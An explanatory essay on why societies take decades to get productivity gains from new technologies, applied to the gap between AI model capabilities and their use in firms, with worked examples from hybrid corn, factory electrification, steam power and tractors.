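# Diffusion lag and unused AI capability: how long societies take to exploit a technology they already have

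## The question and the terms it needs

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people and firms that could use it. It usually takes far longer than invention, and the extra output the technology makes possible tends to come later still. Steam engines, factory electricity and computers each raised measured productivity only decades after their invention. Economists and historians study these delays to learn why societies are slow to make full use of a technology that already works. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, especially large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

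With AI the mismatch is easy to see. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have passed all three steps of the United States medical licensing examination and scored near the 90th percentile of human candidates on the Uniform Bar Examination, according to *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026). *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of leading models on 980 questions from mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which is for investment professionals, and most of them passed all three levels. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 150 years old. The first press report, *Anthropic researcher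 claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (Eisenstadt and Metz), treated the claim as unconfirmed. A few days later, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians had run several proof-checking programs over the proof's 17 million lines of code and found every step valid.

Such results are uneven. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Thai examiners marked free-form bar essays. Five of the eight models scored 12 or less out of 30, below the pass mark of 15, and most of the 42 students also failed.

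Much less has changed inside companies. Nine out of ten senior managers see no measurable improvement in labour productivity, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (early 2026). In late November, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, reported in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) that executives keep telling him a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the rest of the company has not. His account rests on conversations, and nobody has audited the multiples.

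Commentators explain the mismatch in two ways. The Economist's early-2026 article treats it as the usual delay, since personal computers also disappointed for years and productivity picked up only once firms, notably retailers, had built business models around them. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, blames the way people use the models. In remarks that Semafor reported in *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he argued that employees give them tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or absurdly large.

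The other reading is that the models fall short. A few months earlier, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* had cited mounting evidence that the current generation could not transform most firms' productivity. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that talk of a gap between ability and use is a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear market. OpenAI sells the models, so it has an interest in attributing the gap to customers, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that the company's warnings are also advertising. This is a reason to check OpenAI's diagnosis, but it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

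Much of the evidence fits either reading. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need*, a 2026 opinion piece in The National, attributes this to a bottleneck in organisations. But the trial timed individual programmers on code they already knew well, so weak tools would explain the slowdown at least as easily.

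### Four dates, and two ways to count users

Disputes over how slowly a technology spread often come down to which dates each side picked. At least four events matter, and decades can separate any two of them. Invention is the first working demonstration. A usable product follows, one that people outside the laboratory can buy and rely on. Widespread adoption means that a large share of potential users have taken up the technology. The measured effect on productivity is dated to when statisticians can detect it in output figures.

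Economists have names for two of the intervals. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or firm. The productivity lag is the time from invention to a visible rise in productivity. A country can therefore have a short adoption lag and a long productivity lag.

The estimated lag for computers depends heavily on the dates chosen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports a Goldman Sachs economist's estimate that computers took 15 years to show up in the data. That fits a count from the personal computer of the early 1980s to the productivity revival of the 1990s. Counting from the first electronic computers, in the 1940s, gives about fifty years. Both counts are valid, but only the longer one is a productivity lag in the sense used here.

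For language models, a reasonable date of invention is 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all of them use. ChatGPT, the first language-model product that the general public adopted in large numbers, appeared in late 2022. By January 2026 it had more than 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). At about the same time, The Economist judged that the effect on productivity was still largely invisible in the macroeconomic data. So a person who calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history may not disagree with a person who sees the old slow pattern, because the first is talking about adoption and the second about productivity.

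Adoption has to be measured by both breadth, the share of possible users who use a technology at all, and depth, how intensively they use it. The National compares two figures that show how far apart these can be. In the Stanford AI Index, 88 per cent of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one business function in 2025. A firm where one department drafts its newsletters with a chatbot counts in full towards that figure. But generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, accounted for only 5.7 per cent of total working hours in August 2025, according to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. The first figure counts organisations and the second counts hours, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

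### General-purpose technologies

Economists use the term "general-purpose technologies" for the few inventions, such as the steam engine and the computer, that are used in almost every trade. (The abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the GPT in OpenAI's product names.) In the standard account, from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, a general-purpose technology can be used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions where it is used.

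The last of these properties matters most. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe such technologies as opening up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). A better microchip does little for a car maker until its engineers design something around it. The chip makes their research more productive, because the same effort now yields a better product. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this an innovational complementarity. It also works in reverse, since every new use enlarges the market for chips and gives chip makers a reason to improve them.

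The loop helps to explain delay. A chip maker captures only part of the value that a better chip creates for car makers, and a car maker captures only part of the value that its orders create for other chip buyers. Each therefore invests less than would be best for both together and has some reason to wait for the other to invest first, so a technology could spread slowly even if everybody understood it perfectly. The need for what economists call complementary investment can also slow its spread, because a technology yields little without new buildings, processes, skills and software. Electric motors are the textbook case, since their largest gains came only when manufacturers redesigned the factory around them.

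The number of technologies that qualify is less settled. David and Wright prefer the criteria of Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw, who look for wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, potential in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. The waterwheel, the railway, the laser and the internet all meet these criteria, as do ways of organising work such as mass production. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may not be long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggest that some entries on the list are better seen as branches of a deeper breakthrough.

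Language models meet the usual tests for a general-purpose technology fairly comfortably, since lawyers, programmers and doctors all use them, they have improved quickly, and other firms build products on them. People can reasonably disagree about whether they are a new technology or the latest branch of computing, and the choice moves the start of diffusion by about seventy years. If AI is a branch of computing, many of the slow complementary investments, such as digital records and fast networks, are already in place, and we would expect a shorter wait for productivity gains than there was with computers. If it is a new technology, diffusion began only recently, and a few years without a productivity boom are very weak evidence about its eventual effect.

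### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to measured labour and capital combined. Capital includes machines, buildings and software.

Suppose the firm's staff work 10,000 hours a year, use equipment worth $1,000,000 and produce output worth $500,000. Labour productivity is $50 an hour. The firm then buys $200,000 of new software and servers, which raises its capital by 20 per cent. Hours stay the same and output rises by 10 per cent, to $550,000, so labour productivity also rises by 10 per cent, to $55 an hour.

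Part of that gain came simply from having more equipment. To take it out, economists weight the growth of each input by the share of income that it earns. With a typical split of 30 per cent to capital and 70 per cent to labour, the rule of thumb is:

growth of TFP ≈ growth of output − 0.3 × growth of capital − 0.7 × growth of hours

Here TFP growth is 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 0, or about 4 per cent. If output had risen by only 6 per cent, labour productivity would still have risen by 6 per cent, but TFP would not have changed. The extra equipment would account for all the extra output, and the firm would have found no better way of working. Similarly, a country that builds many data centres can raise its output per hour without raising TFP.

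Now suppose the firm buys nothing, but its staff spend 500 of their 10,000 hours working out a new way to organise their work, and output drops by 5 per cent in the meantime. Statisticians count all 10,000 hours as input but don't count the new procedures as output, so labour productivity and TFP both fall by 5 per cent, even though the firm was investing. If the new procedures work, the figures later overstate productivity. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Because of it, you can't tell from weak productivity figures alone whether a technology is failing or firms are still preparing to use it.

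TFP growth has sometimes changed very abruptly. David and Wright find that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, as factories completed their switch to electric power. Someone judging electricity by the productivity figures in 1915 would have underestimated its value.

### Capability overhang and hardware overhang

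Capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people and organisations do with them. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase for abilities that nobody had yet found. He wrote that when OpenAI released GPT-4, neither the company nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do (quoted in Willison 2023). By 2026 the phrase mostly referred to abilities that people knew about but did not use.

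OpenAI alone has used "capability overhang" in several senses. *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same month, compares what the tools can do with the value that people, businesses and countries capture. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) describes a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

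The gap in use and the gap in captured value can move in different directions. If every office worker began to draft emails with a language model, the gap in use would narrow, but the gap in captured value might hardly change, because nobody would read more emails than before. Comparing heavy users with everybody else sets the benchmark too low if the heavy users also miss most of what a model can do, and too high if they use computing power on work of little value. OpenAI concedes that its own comparison of the two groups is an imperfect proxy, since it does not measure the limit of what the tools can do.

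That ceiling is the hard part of any definition. An exam score shows that a model can answer exam questions, but a job involves much more than that. The overhang is therefore huge when measured from exam scores, and smaller when measured by counting only the tasks a model can finish unsupervised in a real firm. Much of the disagreement between the two readings of the mismatch is about where the ceiling is.

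A capability overhang is different from a hardware overhang, which is an older term. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the latter as a situation in which there is already enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software for them. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes the closely related case in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Once the software exists in a hardware overhang, its owners can copy it onto the available machines, so a single powerful system could become a great many almost at once. In a capability overhang, the software already exists but its capabilities go unused. Closing that gap takes training, new procedures, contracts and sometimes new laws, which can't be copied the way software can.

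### A stop in progress

Suppose nobody ever builds an AI model more capable than the best available at the end of 2026, but the existing models stay in use. Given enough time, would people and firms still reshape work and society with those models?

Mollick (2026) argues in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the leading models of September 2026, were "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy" and that people were barely using what they could do. He supports this mainly with his own projects, such as turning a 1977 text adventure game into a playable 3D one. These projects are impressive, but they provide little evidence of what the models could do in ordinary workplaces, such as an insurance company's payroll department.

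We can't answer the question directly from history, because the technologies behind the familiar long delays kept improving while they spread. American farmers adopted tractors in the Wheat Belt in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. The economist Daniel Gross, whom Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to the United States Senate, explains that the early tractor suited only narrow applications and became general enough for wide use later. Some of what looks like slow adoption was therefore a wait for a better machine. If tractors had never improved, farmers whom the first models didn't suit would have kept their horses. For the same reason, an estimate of how widely AI would eventually spread if it stopped improving would be too high if it were based on the history of the tractor or the computer.

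Other effects of a stop would help firms use the models they already have. A firm that expects a much better model next year has a reason not to rebuild its procedures around this year's, and a stop would remove that reason. Staff would also have time to learn one set of tools thoroughly. The National argues that even a slowdown would give companies time to get value from the models they have. While models improve, the overhang can widen even as people use them more, because the models' capabilities keep growing. After a stop, those capabilities would stay fixed, and every new use would narrow the overhang.

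The known ceiling could still rise a little, in Clark's original sense of the word. Mollick did not know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so unprompted during another task. Users of a frozen model would presumably keep making such discoveries for years.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the wide disagreement among forecasts of AI's effect on jobs to several unknowns: how fast capabilities progress, how fast AI spreads, how well it can substitute for human labour, how well firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost. Supposing that capabilities stop improving settles only the first. Prices could keep falling, and programmers could keep writing better software around the same models, so how much people could still achieve with those models depends partly on which of these also stop changing.

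## How long technologies have taken to spread

Measuring how long a technology took to spread requires tracking its use year by year, from when almost nobody uses it until everyone who will ever want it does. Economists worked out how to do this by studying hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing different strains and which yields 15 to 20 per cent more than the older kind. American farmers switched to it between the early 1930s and the late 1950s. Farmers in Iowa switched earlier and faster than farmers in Alabama.

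### The logistic curve

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted one type of curve, the logistic, to the records of each state and crop-reporting district. The curve is S-shaped. Use grows slowly at first, speeds up until it is halfway to its final level, and then slows down again. The formula is:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The slope, b, sets the speed. Changing a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, which sets its origin, the date when the spread begins. In Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a district with a slope of 1.00 took four years to expand hybrid corn from 12 to 88 per cent of its corn acreage, and a district with a slope of 0.5 took eight.

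Griliches then asked why these numbers differed between districts. He dated the origin to the year when a district planted 10 per cent of its corn with hybrid seed. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Most of that gap came from the late supply of suitable seed rather than from farmers' caution. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most.

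The slope depended mainly on profit. A yield gain of 15 or 20 per cent means more bushels on land that already yields well, and more money on a farm with many acres of corn, so farmers in such places switched faster. Profit also explained the ceiling. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 per cent in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the seed paid for itself only on the better or irrigated land, so a farmer could have good reason never to switch.

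In 1961, Mansfield took a similar approach to industry in a study of twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Most of them required firms to buy new equipment, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Mansfield found that firms copied one another faster when an innovation was more profitable and cost less to install. Cost matters partly because expensive equipment is harder to try on a small scale. Almost every Iowa farmer who adopted hybrid seed planted only some of his corn with it the first time, but a brewery can't easily buy part of a machine.

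An S-curve can fit the data well without showing why use follows that shape. One explanation is that technologies spread like epidemics, with people learning from existing users. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to convince. Another explanation is that firms differ. Each firm adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for a business of its size and skills, and if most firms fall somewhere in the middle, total use follows an S-curve even if no firm learns from another. Griliches later wrote that time in his curve was "essentially exogenous". The formula relates use to the date but does not explain what causes adoption.

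### A worked example from American factories

Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and about 50 per cent in 1919. Suppose that they were eventually going to supply all of it, so that K is 100 per cent. The logistic then becomes a straight line if we take the logarithm of the electric share divided by the remaining share:

ln(share / (1 − share)) = a + b × t

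The left-hand side is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 for 1899 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for 1919. It rises by 2.94 in 20 years, so the slope is about 0.147 a year.

To go from 10 to 90 per cent, the same logarithm must rise from −2.20 to 2.20. At 0.147 a year, that takes about 30 years, roughly from 1904 to 1934. A corn district with a slope of 1.00 would have needed between four and five years. Manufacturers took so long because of how they rebuilt their factories, which a later section covers.

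For 1929, ten years after the halfway point, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.47), or about 81 per cent. The actual share was nearly 80 per cent.

That is a good prediction, but a single check is a weak test. A curve with a free slope and a free origin can fit any two points, so only the 1929 figure tests it. The ceiling was also an assumption. With a ceiling of 90 per cent, the prediction for 1929 is about 77 per cent, which is also close to the actual figure. Someone who had only the 1899 and 1919 figures could not have known which ceiling to use.

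While use of a technology is still far below any plausible ceiling, a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so the data contain hardly any information about where growth will stop. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to the first few years of AI use is therefore mostly choosing the ceiling rather than estimating it from the data.

### Why the logistic fails when depth counts

The logistic curve works for hybrid corn and factory motors because both are measured as shares, one of corn acreage and the other of factory power. A share can't go above 100 per cent, so the curve has to flatten. Many of the quantities that matter most for output have no such limit. Once every home in a country has electricity, people go on to buy refrigerators and air conditioners, and the electricity generated per person can keep rising for decades.

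In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. Logistic curves are also hard to draw in practice, because they require the number of potential users and the number of adopters, and few countries kept such records. Countries much more often recorded how many telegrams people sent or how many tons of steel mills produced.

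How intensively people use a technology can also matter more for output than how widely it has spread. Comin and Hobijn cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who studied nineteenth-century cotton mills in Massachusetts and India. Both had mechanical spindles, and Clark argued that labour productivity differed mainly because mills used the spindles more intensively in one place than the other.

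### Dating adoption from the bend in a curve

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, cars, electricity and the internet. They based the estimates on two centuries of data on how much of each technology a country used. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

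The method relies on the shape of growth. The model is set out in full in an earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008). Without the terms that allow for the size and income of the economy, it comes down to:

log of use = c + g × t + h × ln(t − T)

The adoption lag is the year of adoption, T, minus the year of invention. A country's curve depends on the logarithm of the time since adoption, which rises by 0.18 between the fifth and sixth years but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. The curve is therefore steep and flattens quickly soon after adoption, and is almost straight much later. If two countries follow the same curve and use is levelling off faster in one of them in 1950, that country must have adopted the technology more recently.

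Comin and Hobijn first estimate g and h from American data, which they consider the most reliable. They then assume that g and h are the same in every other country and find the c and T that fit each one best. For steam and motor ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. They date the invention to 1788, when an American inventor patented a steamboat, so the lags run from 25 to 171 years.

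The number c measures how much of the technology a country ends up using for its size and income. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used it to estimate the depth of adoption. Across their sample of 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average adoption lag was 42 years. Once non-Western countries had adopted a technology, they used it on average 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did.

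They also found that poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner relative to rich ones, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use them has widened. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), gives two examples. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships lies 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers lies only 11 years behind America's. Yet the vertical distance between the curves, which reflects the difference in depth of use, is larger for computers.

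Fink and colleagues extended the list to 31 technologies by adding electric cars, wind and solar power, and three generations of mobile network. They found an average lag of 41 years across 139 countries. Developing economies used the technologies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced economies.

The table compares the average lags, in years, from the three sets of estimates. The figures for the United States are Comin and Hobijn's averages minus the American lead they reported in 2008.

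| Technology | Invention date used | Comin and Hobijn (2008) | United States alone (2008) | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 110 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 73 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 36 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
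| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| All technologies in the sample | | 47 | | 42 | 41 |

The three overall averages agree closely, but they come from much the same data and the same basic method, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The average is also a poor guide to any particular technology, because the standard deviation in the 2008 estimates was 39 years, nearly as large as the mean. Differences among technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation, and differences among countries for 18 per cent.

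### Averages and leaders

Most of the countries behind the 45-year average were far from the places where inventors and manufacturers were working, so the average is not a forecast of how long an American or British firm will take to use a new invention. The average lag for the telephone was about half a century, but in the United States it was two years. The American lags are more relevant to how AI will spread in the richest economies, and the averages are more relevant to its spread worldwide.

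Even in a leading country, widespread use can come long after adoption. The estimated adoption lag for electricity in the United States is 20 years, which puts adoption at about 1902, but American factories did not get half of their power from electric motors until 1919.

The estimates also don't always measure the time to a technology's first use. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of electricity to the opening of the first commercial power station, in New York in 1882. If adoption meant first use, the American lag would be zero. The estimate is instead 20 years, which is the time until the country's later growth appears to have started, assuming it followed the standard curve.

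Estimates of adoption lags can be badly wrong. The 2008 estimates put Britain's lag for passenger railways five years above the average of 101, implying that Britain adopted them in about 1931, when British passengers had already been travelling by train for a century. Comin and Hobijn explain that the adoption date is hard to pin down when a country's records begin long after adoption, because the adoption curve is nearly straight by then. They discarded estimates that put adoption more than ten years before the invention, but that rule can't catch an estimate that is far too late. Comin and Mestieri later used Germany instead of Britain as one of their reference countries for railways, because the British data lacked the early years. Their average lag for passenger railways is 73 years, down from 101.

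Tractors raise a similar doubt. In the estimates by Fink and colleagues, the median and ninety-ninth percentile lags are both 69 years, which dates adoption to 1961 in about half of the 86 countries. Many adoption dates for fertiliser, which has a different invention date, also fall in 1961. Farmers in dozens of countries did not all start in the same year, so the statistics probably begin in 1961, since the method can't place adoption later than the first year of data. If so, these lags reflect when the records start rather than when farmers adopted tractors.

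All the studies discard many of their results. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology and kept 836. Fink and colleagues kept 57 per cent of their results overall, but only 23 of 110 countries for second-generation mobile networks. The excluded countries often have patchy records, short histories of use or civil wars, so there is no reason to expect their true lags to resemble those of the other countries.

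### The choice of invention date

Every lag in the table depends on the starting date, as it does for computers. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype and get an average lag of 37 years. But electric cars were on the roads around 1900, and counting from then would add more than 70 years.

The lag for mobile networks is counted from the first commercial service, which launched in Japan in 2001 for third-generation networks and in Norway in 2009 for fourth-generation networks. This leaves out the years engineers spent on laboratory work and technical standards. The lag for solar power is counted from a cell at Bell Labs in 1954, so part of the difference between 56 years for solar power and two years for 4G comes from the choice of starting date. For language models, counting from the transformer paper of 2017 instead of from ChatGPT adds about five years,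 nearly as much as the average lag for the internet.

The figures for mobile networks count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use 4G at 135 per cent of the advanced level and describe this as leapfrogging. Because that figure measures coverage, it is better evidence that companies built masts than that people used them.

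### Only the successes

Researchers can measure a lag only for a technology that people eventually adopted. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies that had broad coverage in both rich and poor countries and data on the early phase of diffusion. They assume these are representative of everything invented over the period, and say they know of no more comprehensive data.

Forecasters can't safely assume that a new technology will become a major one. Passenger airships and supersonic airliners both worked, but both have vanished from commercial service, and neither is on the list of technologies used to calculate average adoption lags. The averages show that countries have typically taken several decades to adopt technologies that became major ones, but they don't help predict whether a new one will.

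### Have the lags become shorter?

In the 2008 estimates, a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach countries. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn add that it can't continue forever. The internet's lag was already down to eight years, and a lag can't fall below zero.

Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their table, in which only 3G and 4G date from after 2000, with average lags of seven and two years. Weighting each technology by its number of countries gives an average lag of about 55 years for those invented before 1950 and about 17 for all those invented since. The 15-year figure probably covers all technologies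 invented after 1950.

Some of the fall in measured lags occurs because newer technologies have been observed for less time. Suppose two inventions spread in the same way, with half of all countries adopting after 5 years and the other half after 45. A researcher who studies the first invention 150 years after it appeared finds an average lag of 25 years. One who studies the second after only 15 years finds an average of 5, because the slower countries have not adopted it yet. The data on 4G end in 2023, 14 years after its launch, so they cannot show a lag of 30 years even if some countries will have one.

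This can't account for the whole decline in lags. Airlines had existed for most of a century when the data ended in 2008, so long lags had time to show up. Yet in nine out of ten countries with usable estimates, the lag for passenger aviation was 53 years or less, while half of the countries took at least 115 years to adopt steamships.

It is far less certain how much adoption lags have shrunk for the newest technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags have shrunk by 5.7 per cent for each later year of invention since 1990, about six times the earlier rate. But the estimate rests entirely on the three generations of mobile network, with only 12 observations from advanced economies. Operators can often put new equipment on masts they already own, and customers replace their phones every few years anyway. These advantages don't apply to technologies that require firms to reorganise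 their work.

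## Waiting for the technology to improve: steam engines and tractors

An average lag of four decades may include years spent improving the technology, because inventors seldom start with a finished product. Early steamships burned about 10 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. By 1914 ships needed 1.25 pounds, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). A shipowner who stayed with sail in 1840 and bought a steamer in 1890 was not fifty years late, because the ship he bought was not available in 1840.

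### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Thomas Newcomen's older engines, which pumped water out of mines, condensed the steam inside the cylinder, so every stroke wasted heat on warming the metal again. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure steam cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and very high pressure cut it to 2 pounds in the early twentieth.

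The table gives Crafts's figures for the power installed in Britain and the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, not adjusted for inflation. The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the other costs are for a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
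| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

Sixty years after Watt's patent, steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. Many factory owners kept their waterwheels because water was cheaper. In the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s.

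A better engine could exist for decades without suiting most buyers. Cornish engineers built high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century for tin mines where coal was very expensive. Lancashire mill owners paid much less for coal, so a more fuel-efficient engine saved them less. The high-pressure engine also cost more to install, and spinning needed a reliable source of power. High pressure made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

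Fuel mattered even more at sea, because a steamer's coal takes up space that could hold paying cargo. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but commercial steamships came only in the early 1850s, after higher pressure had halved their coal use. In 1870 steam voyages longer than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable. By the 1890s steamers could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East.

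### What steam added to productivity

Crafts used growth accounting, the method behind the rule of thumb for TFP, to estimate how much steam added to the yearly growth of British output per worker. He looked for two effects: workers had more steam power to use, and each unit of steam power took fewer resources to produce.

In his calculation for factory and mine engines, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year between 1870 and 1910. The engines earned their owners about 2.2 per cent of national income, and growth accounting uses that share as the weight for this kind of capital. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 per cent a year.

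Crafts estimated the second effect from the fall in the cost of steam power. If wages and the prices of coal and other inputs stay the same, a cheaper horsepower must take fewer inputs. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over forty years, that adds about 0.05 per cent a year to growth, bringing the engines' total contribution from both effects to 0.14 per cent a year.

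The saving is probably a little too large. Crafts applied it to all the horsepower in use at the end of the period, but at the 1870 price people would have bought less.

He made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table shows each contribution to the growth of output per worker, in per cent a year. The last column includes only the improvement in efficiency, not the effect of having more steam capital.

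| Period | Engines in factories and mines | Railways | Steamships | Total | Efficiency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Steam's contribution to labour productivity growth peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's invention. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by roughly 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 1.15 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam accounts for at most about a twentieth of the earlier growth, and for about a quarter of the later growth. In a companion article, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Crafts attributes the whole acceleration in labour productivity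 during the industrial revolution to technological change, but very little of it to steam.

These figures don't measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. Investors who put money into railways would have put some of it into canals or other projects and earned a return there. For this reason, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that only the efficiency gain should count. This roughly halves the estimates after 1850 but doesn't change when they peak.

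Growth accounting also misses gains that steam made possible in other industries, such as those from factories that could grow larger with a steady source of power. Crafts thinks these gains were negligible before 1850. The main inventions in textiles, for example, were originally designed for other forms of power. The gains may have been much larger after 1850, in which case counting them would make steam's effect look later still.

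Steam took a long time to affect the economy partly because steam engines at first earned a small share of national income. Steam horsepower per worker grew by about 4 or 5 per cent a year in every period, including the earliest. But before 1800 steam engines earned only 0.1 per cent of national income, so this growth added almost nothing to the total. The same growth rate mattered once that share had passed 2 per cent. Growth in horsepower would have slowed long before then if new users had not kept adopting better engines.

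### Tractors without obstacles

American farmers also seemed to take too long to buy tractors. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Allowing for inflation, a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought tractors much faster after 1940. The economist Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. Economists have blamed the delay on credit, farm size and the way plantations organised their tenants.

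In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) asked how fast tractors would have spread without these obstacles. In their model, all farmers know about tractors and how to use them. They rent machines, horses and land by the year, so nobody needs a loan or a farm big enough to make full use of a tractor. Each year they choose the most profitable mix at that year's prices. Because nothing in the model makes farmers slow to adopt tractors, any delay has to come from prices and from the machines.

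Wages affect whether a farmer buys a tractor because horses need more labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that working a field takes $40 and 100 hours of labour with horses, or $60 and 40 hours with a tractor. At 25 cents an hour the horses cost $65 and the tractor $70, so the farmer keeps the horses. At 50 cents an hour the horses cost $90 and the tractor $80, so the farmer switches, although neither the tractor nor its price has changed. Actual farm wages, adjusted for inflation, were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

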